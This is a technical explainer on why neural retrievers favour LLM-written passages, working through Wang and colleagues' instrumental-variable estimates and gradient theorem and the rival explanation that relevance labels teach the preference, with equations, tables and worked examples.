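| Passage meaning → true relevance ← query meaning | Relevance depends on what the searcher asks and what the passage conveys. |
| True relevance → score | Training teaches the retriever to estimate relevance. |
| Perplexity → score | Scores fell as perplexity rose in the temperature experiment, and a passage has its perplexity before any retriever scores it. |

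The last arrow, from perplexity to relevance score, is disputed. The score can't cause the perplexity, because the perplexity comes first, but a third factor could still affect both.

The graph has no arrow from source to meaning, because the researchers assume that rewriting preserves meaning. It also has no direct arrow from source to score, so LLM authorship can affect the score only through perplexity.

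The graph also has no arrow from perplexity to true relevance. Wang and colleagues call this an assumption and concede that a passage's coherence may affect its relevance. But they argue that LLMs, unlike people, generate text with low perplexity as a goal, so the perplexity of LLM text has fallen below the range in which a lower value could indicate a more relevant passage. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They suggest treating perplexity below some threshold as unrelated to relevance, but don't estimate the threshold.

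### Confounding, and how an instrument avoids it

A confounder is a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. In this graph, the passage's meaning is a confounder because it affects perplexity directly and affects the score through relevance.

A retriever that ignores perplexity can still give lower scores to passages with higher perplexity. For example, its collection might contain plain passages that answer the query directly, with perplexity 20 and score 0.8, and technical passages that answer it only in part, with perplexity 40 and score 0.6. A regression, which fits a straight line through the data, would show the score dropping by 0.01 for each extra unit of perplexity, though the true effect is zero.

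Researchers can sometimes remove a confounder by measuring it and comparing only cases in which it is equal. That is hard here because the confounder is meaning, and nobody has a complete measure of it. The alternative is to use an instrument, which changes the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. The tutorial *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?* compares an instrument to a coin flip that decides which patient gets a drug and affects recovery only through the drug.

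Some patients ignore the coin for reasons that may be related to their health, but the calculation still works. Suppose 80% of patients take the drug after heads and 20% after tails, and 56% recover after heads and 50% after tails. Heads then raises drug use by 60 percentage points and recovery by 6. If the drug helps everyone equally, it must raise the chance of recovery by 6/60, or 10 percentage points.

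An instrument has to meet three conditions:

1. It changes the supposed cause.
2. It is unrelated to the confounders.
3. It affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.

Wang and colleagues use the source of the passage as their instrument, and it clearly meets the first condition. In their comparisons at temperatures from 0 to 0.6, the rewrites had an average log perplexity 0.38 to 0.44 lower than the human passages, which corresponds to a perplexity about a third lower.

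Source also satisfies the second condition well, probably better than most instruments in economics do. Each passage has a human version and an LLM version, so the two groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions, and human passages can't have higher perplexity just because people wrote about harder topics.

The third condition is harder to defend because no statistical test can establish it. The course page *Instrumental variables* explains this for the closely related requirement that an instrument be unconnected to omitted causes. Researchers have to argue for the condition from what they know about the subject.

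### The two regressions

The method is two-stage least squares. Let $S_d$ be 1 if an LLM wrote passage $d$ and 0 if a person did, let $P_d$ be the passage's perplexity, and let $\hat R_{q,d}$ be the retriever's score for the passage and query $q$. With the constant terms $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ written out, the first stage predicts perplexity from source alone:

$$P_d=\alpha_1+\beta_1S_d+\tilde P_d$$

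The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the gap in average perplexity between the sources, and $\tilde P_d$ is whatever source can't predict, including the effect of the passage's subject. The second stage drops $\tilde P_d$ and uses only the predicted perplexity, $\hat P_d=\hat\alpha_1+\hat\beta_1S_d$, to explain the score:

$$\hat R_{q,d}=\alpha_2+\beta_2\hat P_d+\tilde R_{q,d}$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the estimated effect of one unit of perplexity on the score, and $\tilde R_{q,d}$ is the rest of the score. A negative $\beta_2$ means that lower perplexity raises the score.

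Wang and colleagues ran this on six retrievers and three collections, using only pairs in which the passage is relevant to the query. DL19 has 43 web queries over MS MARCO passages, TREC-COVID has 50 queries over biomedical papers, and SCIDOCS has 1,000 queries over scientific papers. In the table, "BERT" and "RoBERTa" are bi-encoders trained from those language models, and coCondenser is another bi-encoder with an extra stage of pre-training. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

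| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 estimates are significant, and all ten are negative. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests. Six of the other eight are negative too. The evidence is strongest on DL19, where five of the six retrievers have a significant effect, and weakest on SCIDOCS, where only RoBERTa does.

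The two retrievers score on different scales, so RoBERTa's −28.15 doesn't mean that perplexity affects it 1,400 times as much as it affects Contriever. Contriever's effect on TREC-COVID is only −0.05, but it has the smallest p-value in that column, 0.0000007. A fair comparison would divide each effect by a typical score gap between neighbouring results, much as MacAvaney and colleagues did when they set their thresholds.

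The p-values may also be too small. DL19 has about 95 relevant passages per query and TREC-COVID about 430, and scores for the same query tend to be correlated. If the regression counts every query-passage pair as a separate observation, it treats 50 TREC-COVID queries as more than 20,000 independent tests.

### What the estimate measures

With only two sources, the two stages reduce to simple arithmetic. The predicted perplexity takes just two values, the average for human passages and the average for LLM passages. The second-stage line then has to pass through the average score at each of these values, so its slope is

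$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\text{mean score}_{\text{LLM}}-\text{mean score}_{\text{human}}}{\text{mean perplexity}_{\text{LLM}}-\text{mean perplexity}_{\text{human}}}$$

This is the same ratio as in the drug example. In *Two Stage Least Squares and Modern IV Estimators*, Yoo calls it the Wald estimator, which is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the supposed cause.

Suppose human passages average a perplexity of 30 and a score of 0.70, and the rewrites average 20 and 0.72. The estimated effect of perplexity on the score is then 0.02/(−10), or −0.002 per unit of perplexity.

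If the retriever ignored perplexity and the whole gain of 0.02 came from the rewrites being shorter, the four averages would be the same, so the estimate would still be −0.002. The same would be true if the gain came from rarer words or anything else that LLMs do differently.

The same calculation would also appear to show an effect of length. If human passages average 60 words and the rewrites 56, the result is 0.02/(−4), or −0.005 per extra word. The p-value would be about the same as for perplexity, since both regressions in effect test whether the two average scores differ. A significant entry in the table is therefore good evidence that a retriever gives LLM versions higher scores on average, but it is evidence about perplexity only if the exclusion restriction holds.

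The size of the possible error is easy to work out. Let $\gamma$ be the part of the score gap that comes from source by routes other than perplexity, and let $\Delta P$ be the perplexity gap, here −10. The score gap is then $\beta_2\Delta P+\gamma$, and dividing by $\Delta P$ gives

$$\hat\beta_2=\beta_2+\frac{\gamma}{\Delta P}$$

If the true effect of perplexity is −0.0005 and other features of LLM text add 0.015 to the score, the estimate is −0.0005 − 0.0015, or −0.002, which is four times the true effect. The estimate can also have the wrong sign. If lower perplexity reduced scores, with $\beta_2=+0.001$, and other features added 0.03, the estimate would again be −0.002.

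The TREC-COVID results have a further problem. Before any correction, RoBERTa had a Relative Δ of −48.1 over its top three results and ANCE had −33.6, so both ranked LLM versions well above human ones. Yet their estimates are positive. Taken at face value, lower perplexity slightly reduced their scores, and the LLM versions scored lower on average. The two findings can both be true, because the regression averages over hundreds of relevant passages per query while the ranking measure depends on the top three. But then the average effect of perplexity can't be what puts LLM text at the top for these two retrievers. (Neither positive estimate is significant, so the true effects could still be negative.)

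### Other routes from source to score

The sources also differ in length and word rarity, at least two other factors that could affect scores directly. Huang, Bi and colleagues measured both on the Cocktail benchmark. Its Llama 2 rewrites are shorter than the human passages by 5.6% on MS MARCO, 16.1% on TREC-COVID and 4.6% on SCIDOCS. On MS MARCO, the rewrites also use slightly rarer words, by about 0.15 standard deviations on a measure of how few passages contain a word, compared with a difference of 0.27 standard deviations in perplexity.

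To test the effect of length, the researchers had another LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, write versions longer than the human passages. The table shows ΔNDSR@5 with the original short rewrites and with the longer ones. It covers the three retrievers that also appear, with the same training, in Wang and colleagues' table.

| Collection | Length compared with human text | ANCE | TAS-B | coCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
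| DL19 | −5.6% → +38.7% | −0.073 → −0.092 | −0.224 → −0.039 | −0.072 → −0.065 |
| TREC-COVID | −16.1% → +8.4% | −0.162 → −0.028 | −0.328 → −0.115 | −0.340 → −0.056 |
| SCIDOCS | −4.6% → +5.0% | −0.040 → −0.023 | −0.054 → −0.075 | −0.058 → −0.074 |

Most of the preference disappears on TREC-COVID, where the original rewrites were much shorter than the human passages. Two of the three preferences grow on SCIDOCS, where the difference in length was small. All nine values stay negative, although several are too small to be statistically significant. Length probably accounts for part of the score gap on TREC-COVID, and the instrumental estimate would include that part in the effect of perplexity.

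The longer versions come from a different LLM and may also differ in perplexity and style, so the comparison can't measure the share due to length. It still makes the exclusion restriction hard to accept as it stands.

### How the perplexity account can be defended

One defence is that a feature of LLM text violates the exclusion restriction only if it affects relevance scores other than through perplexity. If shorter text scores higher just because it is more predictable, then the effect of length is part of the perplexity effect that Wang and colleagues set out to measure. This defence could work for some features, but probably not for rare words. Rare words normally make a text harder to predict, so low perplexity would not explain why text containing them scored higher.

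The temperature experiment is a better defence. It compares LLM text with other LLM text, so a general bonus for LLM style can't explain why scores fall as temperature rises. Any alternative explanation needs a factor other than perplexity that changes with temperature and lowers the score. Small losses of meaning or changes in length or vocabulary could explain the fall, but each of these needs its own evidence.

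Temperature could serve as a second instrument. If source and temperature both affect scores only through perplexity, they should give the same $\beta_2$. *Do Institutions Cause Prosperity?* notes that comparing several instruments partially checks assumptions that are otherwise untestable. The check is partial because two flawed instruments can agree.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar check, repeating the two regressions with rewrites made at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and keeping source as the instrument. They found that the estimates hardly changed, and they conclude that the effect of perplexity doesn't depend on temperature.

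However, the small changes that did occur don't fit the account. On SCIDOCS, the perplexity gap between human text and rewrites shrank by 7%, from 0.41 at temperature 0 to 0.38 at 0.6. If perplexity alone produced the score gap, the score gap should also have shrunk by 7% and $\beta_2$ should have stayed the same. Instead, RoBERTa's $\beta_2$ went from −6.02 to −6.47. Multiplying each estimate by its perplexity gap gives a score gap of 2.47 at temperature 0 and 2.46 at 0.6. BERT's score gap was just as steady, at 0.94 and 0.93, and both retrievers' score gaps were also steady on the other two collections.

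The change in perplexity was small, and Wang and colleagues consider variation of this size similar to sampling error. But sampling error should affect retrievers differently, and the estimates for BERT and RoBERTa rise by almost the same percentage in each collection. Temperatures below 0.6 may barely affect scores, or the researchers may have combined new perplexities with a single set of scores. Either way, these figures don't show that scores change with perplexity.

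Wang and colleagues also found that subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity from the scores reduces source bias, as their account predicts. But a penalty on low perplexity would lower the scores of LLM text whatever the cause of the bias, because LLM text has lower perplexity. Their remaining argument is a theorem that, under certain conditions, the gradients of retrieval training and masked language modelling are positively related, which would explain why retrievers might respond to perplexity.

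## The argument that retrieval training and language-model training share gradients

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why low perplexity would raise a passage's score. They argue that masked language modelling and retrieval training push a network's vectors in the same direction, so a retriever that starts from a language model can't fully separate predictable text from relevant text. If they are right, the preference for predictable text would arise regardless of the relevance labels.

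### What a shared gradient would mean

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number inside a network increases, and training moves the numbers a small step in the opposite direction. If the gradient for two numbers is (2, −1), training lowers the first and raises the second.

The dot product of two losses' gradients at the same point shows whether a small step that reduces one loss also reduces the other. Suppose the first loss has the gradient (2, −1) and the second has (1, 1), so the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1. A small step to reduce the second loss might lower both parameters by 0.01, which changes the first loss by about −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01. If the dot product were negative, the step would increase the first loss, and if it were zero, the step would barely change it. Papers usually report the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the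 two gradients and runs from −1 to 1.

Wang and colleagues define a document's language-modelling loss as its log perplexity and its retrieval loss as minus its score. They take the gradients of both losses with respect to the vectors that the encoder outputs for the document's tokens. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a small change to the vectors that makes the document more predictable also tends to raise its score.

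### The theorem

Take a document of $n$ tokens. The encoder turns token $l$ into a vector $h_l$ of length 1. The decoder, a matrix $W$ with one column for each word in the vocabulary, turns that vector into a probability for each word. A real decoder uses softmax, which exponentiates the entries of $h_lW$ before dividing them by their total. To keep the algebra simple, Wang and colleagues leave out the exponentials and assume that the entries are positive:

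$$p_l=\frac{h_lW}{k_l},\qquad k_l=\sum_v (h_lW)_v$$

The two losses are

$$L_{\text{MLM}}=-\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log p_l(t_l),\qquad L_{\text{ret}}=-\,\bar q\cdot\bar h$$

where $t_l$ is the actual token at position $l$, $\bar h$ is the average of the document's token vectors and $\bar q$ is the average of the query's. Averaging token vectors in this way is known as mean pooling. The first loss hides nothing from the encoder, so it measures how well the network can reproduce words it has already seen. Real masked language modelling is harder.

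The theorem has three conditions:

1. The pooled vectors of a query and a relevant document are collinear, meaning $\bar q=\lambda\bar h$ for some positive $\lambda$.
2. The decoder is semi-orthogonal, meaning $WW^T=I$. The rows of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.
3. The encoder and decoder still fit each other after fine-tuning, so that decoding a token's vector gives back the token.

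Under these conditions, according to Theorem 1,

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{ret}}}{\partial h_l}=\frac{\lambda k_l}{n(1-k_l)}\cdot\frac{\partial L_{\text{MLM}}}{\partial h_l}$$

and the factor in front is positive. Each token's retrieval gradient would then be a positive rescaling of its language-modelling gradient.

### Checking the proof

In retrieval training, the gradient for any token is $-\bar q/n$, which equals $-\lambda\bar h/n$ under the first condition. Training therefore pulls every token's vector in the same direction, towards the pooled query.

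For language modelling, Wang and colleagues start from the standard softmax gradient, $\frac1n(p_l-x_l)W^T$, where $x_l$ has a 1 for the actual token and a 0 for every other word. The second condition turns $p_lW^T$ into $h_l/k_l$, and they use the third to replace $x_lW^T$ with $h_l$. This gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{MLM}}}{\partial h_l}=\frac1n\left(\frac{1}{k_l}-1\right)h_l$$

The language-modelling gradient for a token lies along that token's own vector, while the retrieval gradient lies along the average of all the token vectors. The published proof makes the two match by giving every token the sum of all the tokens' language-modelling gradients. That is a mistake, because once the encoder has produced its vectors, the prediction for one token depends only on that token's vector. Even with the sum, the last step works only if $k_l$ is the same for every token.

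The mismatch might be small in practice. Pavlova and Makhlouf (2025), in *MOSAIC*, describe a known tendency of text vectors to cluster in a narrow cone. If a document's token vectors do this, each one points in roughly the same direction as their average.

The factor $k_l/(1-k_l)$ is a bigger problem. Under the second condition, the entries of $h_lW$ are positive and their squares add up to 1, so their sum, $k_l$, can't be less than 1. For example, the squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, but 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4. Wang and colleagues put $k_l$ below 1 because they misapply an inequality about averages. At $k_l=1.4$ the factor is −3.5, which would mean that lower perplexity reduces the score. However, their proof also has the wrong sign on the language-modelling gradient, and the two errors cancel.

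Even with the right sign, the factor is undefined under the third condition. If decoding a token's vector gives back the token with certainty, all but one of the entries of $h_lW$ are zero, so $k_l$ is 1 and the factor divides by zero. The language-modelling gradient above is also zero in this case, so no multiple of it can equal the retrieval gradient. The condition also can't hold for all of BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 words, because with vectors of 768 numbers, this kind of decoder can reproduce at most 768 different words with certainty.

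The third condition could still be approximately true, with $k_l$ slightly above 1. But the proof also applies the softmax gradient to a decoder without softmax. In the simplified decoder, doubling the token's vector $h_l$ doubles every entry of $h_lW$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scaling $h_l$ therefore doesn't change the loss, so the true gradient is perpendicular to $h_l$, whereas the gradient in the proof is parallel to it.

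### A document of two words

In a small example that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, the vocabulary contains only "boil" and "egg", the document contains each word once, and $W$ is the identity matrix. The probabilities are then the two entries of a token's vector, each divided by their sum. The pooled query is (0.7, 0.7).

| | Vector for "boil" | Vector for "egg" | Probability of the right word | Perplexity | Pooled document | Score |
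|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.57 | 1.75 | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 |
| After | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.77 | 1.29 | (0.62, 0.62) | 0.87 |

The first two conditions hold exactly in both rows, and the third comes closer to holding in the second row. Perplexity falls, but so does the score, because better prediction makes the vectors for the two words more distinct, which shortens their average. A retriever that rescales pooled vectors to length 1 would give both versions the same score. The example shows that the conditions don't guarantee the result, but it has only two dimensions, so it can't show how real retrievers behave.

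With an ordinary softmax decoder, the calculation needs none of the three conditions. Write $w_v$ for the column of $W$ that belongs to word $v$. The dot product of the two gradients at token $l$ is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\bar q\cdot w_{t_l}-\sum_v p_l(v)\,\bar q\cdot w_v\right)$$

The two objectives agree at a token if the actual word matches the query better than the words the decoder predicted there do on average. For the query about boiling an egg, this is plausible at "boiling" and less so at "it". The algebra alone doesn't determine whether the tokens where the objectives agree outweigh those where they don't, because that depends on how the passage's words relate to the query.

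### From gradients to rankings

Wang and colleagues derive two corollaries from the theorem. The first compares a human-written document $d_1$ with its LLM rewrite $d_2$, both relevant to the query. Let $\ell_l(d)$ be the log perplexity of token $l$ and $c_l$ the theorem's factor. For small changes,

$$s(q,d_1)-s(q,d_2)\approx-\sum_{l}c_l\left[\ell_l(d_1)-\ell_l(d_2)\right]$$

If every $c_l$ is positive and the rewrite is more predictable than the human version at every token, the rewrite gets the higher score. For example, with two tokens, a $c_l$ of 0.1 for each, and drops in log perplexity of 0.3 and 0.5, the rewrite would score 0.08 higher.

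This approximation is reliable only for small changes, and a rewrite changes so many words that its tokens don't line up with the original's. The corollary also requires lower perplexity at every token, but the perplexity measurements of rewrites are averages over whole passages. When Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders, the more predictable version got the higher score only about half the time.

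Corollary 2 applies the same reasoning to two retrievers built from the same language model. If one has a lower average language-modelling loss at every position, it should give relevant documents higher scores, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it ranks better. That conclusion doesn't follow, because raising every document's score equally leaves the rankings unchanged.

To test the second corollary, the researchers attached the original language-modelling decoder to six fine-tuned retrievers and measured their perplexity on the test collections. They compared perplexity with ranking accuracy (NDCG@3 averaged over DL19, TREC-COVID and SCIDOCS), which ranged from 42.7 for the RoBERTa retriever to 53.5 for coCondenser. Retrievers with lower perplexity ranked documents more accurately, except for Contriever.

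The other five retrievers fit the pattern, but three of them are outside the corollary's scope. ANCE and the RoBERTa retriever start from RoBERTa, and TAS-B starts from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Only the BERT retriever, coCondenser and Contriever start from BERT itself, and Contriever is the exception to the pattern. Pooling can't explain the exception, because Contriever uses mean pooling, as the theorem assumes. Even a perfect correlation might have another cause, since a better-trained network could improve at both tasks without any shared gradient.

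Together, the two corollaries imply that more accurate retrievers favour LLM text more strongly. If so, NDCG@3 and Relative Δ should have a strong negative correlation across the six retrievers. The correlation calculated from Wang and colleagues' results is −0.21 on DL19, −0.25 on TREC-COVID and +0.68 on SCIDOCS. With only six retrievers, none is reliably different from zero.

Huang, Bi and colleagues tested more retrievers on more data. The averages below cover their 14 datasets. DRAGON is a bi-encoder trained on MS MARCO, and BGE is a general-purpose embedding model.

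| Retriever | Average NDCG@5 | Average ΔNDSR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 0.498 | −0.106 |
| DRAGON | 0.594 | −0.099 |
| BGE | 0.601 | −0.013 |
| E5 | 0.588 | +0.007 |

DRAGON is far more accurate than ANCE but has about the same preference for LLM text. BGE and E5 are about as accurate as DRAGON and have almost no preference on average. High accuracy therefore doesn't require a strong preference for LLM text. But these retrievers differ in much more than accuracy, so the comparison can't rule out a trade-off among otherwise identical models.

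### How well the conditions fit real retrievers

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only bi-encoders with mean pooling. They defend the collinearity condition by arguing that training pulls queries and relevant documents together. But two vectors that point in exactly the same direction have a cosine similarity of 1, so the condition describes a pair that the retriever has already matched perfectly, and the score can rise only if the vectors get longer.

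The assumption that the decoder is semi-orthogonal has weaker support. BERT's decoder has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. The researchers ignore that function, multiply the layers together to get $W$, and compare the overall size of $WW^T$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) with the size of its diagonal. They report a ratio of about 50 and take it as evidence that the diagonal dominates. If $WW^T$ were the identity matrix, the ratio would be 1. For 768-dimensional vectors it can't exceed about 28 for any weights, so the reported figure must be wrong. The researchers also point out that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but trained weights aren't random.

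The paper gives better evidence that the encoder and decoder still work together after fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune retrievers in very small steps, and the fine-tuned encoders reached relatively low perplexity when paired with the original decoder. This supports a loose version of the third condition, though not the exact inverse that the proof uses.

Two other simplifications matter even if all three conditions hold. One is that the retrieval loss has no negatives. Real retrievers train on a contrastive loss. A bonus for predictable text would not reduce this loss if it raised the scores of positives and negatives equally.

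The other is that training changes the network's weights, which all tokens share, and the two gradients can have opposite signs for a weight even when every token's factor is positive. Suppose that increasing one weight raises the language-modelling loss by 1.0 through one token and lowers it by 0.9 through another, for a total of +0.1. If the retrieval gradient multiplies these effects by 1 and 2, its total is 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. The two objectives then push the weight in opposite directions, although both factors are positive.

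### Retrievers built on left-to-right models

The argument changes for the many newer retrievers that start from LLMs that read from left to right. The vector at each position in these models predicts the next token, so there is no reason for it to decode to its own token. Many of these retrievers also represent a text with only the last token's vector. The retrieval loss then has a gradient at only that output vector, while the language-modelling loss has one at nearly all of them. Multiplying a nonzero gradient by a positive factor can't give zero, so Theorem 1 could hold only at the last position.

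Even there, the two tasks can compete. In *ULME*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to embed queries and answer them. The vector at the query's last token has to summarise the query for retrieval and also predict the first word of the answer. Using that vector for both tasks gave an embedding score of 58.6. Inserting four extra positions between query and answer to separate the tasks raised the score to 63.8, and also raised the score on a general knowledge test by 2 points.

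Language modelling still seems to help retrieval in this system. With the extra positions, removing the language-modelling loss lowered the embedding score from 63.8 to 61.0. Some of that drop may be indirect, because another loss trains the query vector to match the answer's vectors, and language modelling shapes those vectors.

Retrieval training doesn't clearly improve language modelling in return. Liu and colleagues observe that LLMs fine-tuned only with a contrastive loss become good embedders but can no longer generate usable text. *GEM* (2026) keeps a language-modelling loss during retrieval training so that the model won't forget how to predict tokens. If retrieval training also improved language modelling, as Theorem 1 suggests, this precaution would be unnecessary.

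Better language modelling doesn't always produce better vectors for retrieval. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian language models with 160 million and 560 million parameters. The larger one had the lower language-modelling loss, but before contrastive training it was worse at separating matching texts from non-matching ones. This counts against a general link between the two abilities, but it doesn't refute Corollary 2, which compares retrievers built from the same model.

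### Evidence from training on both objectives

Pavlova and Makhlouf's experiment is closer to the theorem's setting because they trained a text encoder on masked language modelling and a contrastive loss at the same time. They consider the two objectives aligned in theory, since each maximises a lower bound on mutual information (how much knowing one piece of text reduces uncertainty about another). But two losses can both maximise such a bound and still have gradients that point in different directions.

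In practice, the researchers had to stop masked language modelling from dominating joint training. The task involves picking the right word from a whole vocabulary, which they say produces larger losses and gradients than picking the right text from a batch, so they restricted it to newly added specialist terms. On eight biomedical tests, the average score was 53.9 after joint training and 54.6 after a further stage with only the contrastive loss. They also cite earlier work in which continued masked language modelling alone made the encoder worse at telling texts apart, although under Corollary 2 it should have helped.

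*Think Then Embed* (2025) reports clearer harm in a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Adding a text-generation loss to contrastive training lowered the model's embedding scores, and giving the contrastive loss more weight recovered part of the drop. The paper suggests that conflicting gradients may be one cause, and that the model's last layer may also be too specialised in predicting tokens to produce good embeddings. The drop in scores alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

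Measuring the gradients would be more direct, and researchers have done this for a related pair of tasks, understanding images and generating them. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) compares the two tasks' gradients in the model Janus-Pro-7B over 200 small batches. Their average cosine similarity was −0.0001, indistinguishable from zero. But gradients from successive batches of the same task also had an average similarity of only 0.04 for understanding and 0.006 for generation, so even gradients from a single task are only weakly aligned when a model has billions of weights.

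*Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports negative similarities for the same two tasks in a different system. It also uses the dot product to predict how a training step on one task will change the loss on the other, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.84. The same measurement on a BERT retriever, with masked language modelling and a full contrastive loss, would test the claim of shared gradients without relying on the theorem's three conditions.

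## The view that relevance labels teach the preference

The argument from shared gradients would apply whatever the relevance labels looked like, but a rival explanation attributes the preference to the labels. Annotators mark some passages and not others, the marked passages differ in style from the rest, and the contrastive loss rewards a retriever for using any difference that separates the two groups. In 2020, MacAvaney and colleagues guessed that annotators may be more likely to select formally written answers. Huang, Bi and colleagues have since turned the idea into a theory of source bias. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) studies a broader version, in which retrievers learn a relevance prior, the probability $P(R=1\mid d)$ that document $d$ is labelled relevant, judged from the document alone.

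Suppose that one candidate in ten is a positive, and that 70% of positives but only 50% of negatives are fluent. A fluent candidate then has about a 13% chance of being a positive, and any other candidate has about a 6% chance. Ravuru and Srivastava define a spurious correlation as an attribute that changes the probability of the label, as fluency does here. That definition also covers attributes that make a passage relevant, so whether fluency is spurious depends on what annotators were supposed to record.

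### How labelled passages differ from the rest

Huang and colleagues split the MS MARCO collection into passages labelled relevant to at least one training query and all other passages. They compared the two groups on perplexity and word rarity. The rarity of a word $t$ is its inverse document frequency,

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N}{1+\text{df}(t)}$$

where $N$ is the number of passages and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word found in half of them has an IDF of 0.7, and a word found in 8,800 of them has an IDF of 6.9. A passage's score is the median over its words.

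The table gives the differences in standard deviations, next to the same differences between LLM rewrites and human originals.

| Comparison on MS MARCO | Perplexity | Word rarity |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled passages minus unlabelled passages | −0.214 | +0.047 |
| LLM rewrites minus human originals | −0.274 | +0.145 |

Passages labelled relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words, and LLM text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learned to favour these features from the labels would also favour LLM text.

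However, the differences are small. If perplexity followed a bell curve in both groups, a random labelled passage would have lower perplexity than a random unlabelled one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For word rarity, the labelled passage would have the higher score about 51% of the time.

The perplexity pattern also appears outside MS MARCO. Labelled passages had lower perplexity than unlabelled ones in every other collection that Huang and colleagues could check (in two collections, every passage has a label). LLM rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals in all 12 distinct collections, whether Llama or Qwen3-8B made the predictions. With Qwen3-8B, average perplexity fell from 31.1 to 17.8 on FiQA, a set of financial questions and answers, but only from 10.6 to 9.6 on HotpotQA.

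The unlabelled group also contains many relevant passages that no editor marked. If these resemble the labelled ones, the gap between relevant and irrelevant passages is larger than the gap in the table. But the gap between labelled and unlabelled passages matters more for the theory, because training treats unlabelled passages as negatives whether or not they are relevant.

A bigger problem is that retrievers train against only some of the unlabelled passages, and these hard negatives could be better written than the average unlabelled passage. Developers often don't publish the negatives they used, so Huang and colleagues present their figures as describing the collection, not any particular retriever's training data.

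### How the loss rewards a stylistic difference

Let $a(d)$ be 1 if a passage is fluent and 0 if it isn't, and suppose that a retriever scores passages as

$$s(q,d)=r(q,d)+w\,a(d)$$

where $r(q,d)$ measures how well the passage matches the query and $w$ is a bonus for fluency that is the same for every query. Let $\pi_d$ be candidate $d$'s share of the total in the InfoNCE loss. With a temperature of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is

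$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_{d\in S}\pi_d\,a(d)-a(d^+)$$

The sum is the candidates' average fluency, weighted by their shares. Training moves $w$ against the slope, so the bonus grows whenever the positive is more fluent than this average.

In the earlier example of the loss, the positive had a share of 0.84 and two negatives split the remaining 0.16. If only the positive is fluent, the slope is 0.84 − 1 = −0.16 and training raises the bonus. If both negatives are fluent and the positive isn't, the slope is +0.16 and training lowers the bonus by the same amount. If all three are fluent, the bonus doesn't change. Over many queries, the bonus grows if the positives are fluent more often than the negatives.

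A bi-encoder can reward fluency through its vectors, even though no real retriever has a separate number for it. If every query vector has a component of 0.5 along some direction, and the document encoder moves fluent passages by 0.4 along that direction, every fluent passage scores 0.2 higher (0.5 × 0.4) for every query.

### How large the bonus should become

The fluency bonus stops growing once it matches the statistics of the training data. Suppose that each query has one negative, that 70% of positives and 50% of negatives are fluent, and that the two passages match the query equally well. Only pairs with exactly one fluent passage affect the bonus. The fluent passage is the positive in 35% of all pairs (0.7 × 0.5) and the negative in 15% (0.3 × 0.5), so it is the positive in 70% of the pairs that affect the bonus. The loss is lowest when the retriever gives the fluent passage a 70%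 probability of being the positive, which requires a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Huang and colleagues give a general version of this result. Suppose that a query comes with $K+1$ candidates, of which one is drawn from the distribution of positives, $p_{\text{pos}}(d\mid q)$, and the others from the distribution of negatives, $p_{\text{neg}}(d\mid q)$. If the order is random, the probability that candidate $i$ is the positive is proportional to

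$$p_{\text{pos}}(d_i\mid q)\prod_{j\ne i}p_{\text{neg}}(d_j\mid q)$$

Dividing by the product of $p_{\text{neg}}$ over all candidates, which is the same for every $i$, leaves $p_{\text{pos}}(d_i\mid q)/p_{\text{neg}}(d_i\mid q)$. InfoNCE is lowest when each candidate's share equals its probability of being the positive. At a temperature of 1, the best possible score is therefore the logarithm of this density ratio, plus a term that depends only on the query:

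$$s^*(q,d)=C(q)+\log p_{\text{pos}}(d\mid q)-\log p_{\text{neg}}(d\mid q)$$

The term $C(q)$ doesn't affect the order of the documents. In the example, the ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for fluent passages and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the others, and their logarithms again differ by 0.85.

The researchers then separate a document's meaning, $m$, from its artifacts, $a$:

$$s^*(q,d)=\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(m\mid q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(a\mid q,m)}{p_{\text{neg}}(a\mid q,m)}+C(q)$$

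The second logarithm is the reward for style. It varies with style only if positive and negative passages still differ in style when the query and meaning are held fixed. The differences in the table don't establish this, because the table compares passages on all subjects at once.

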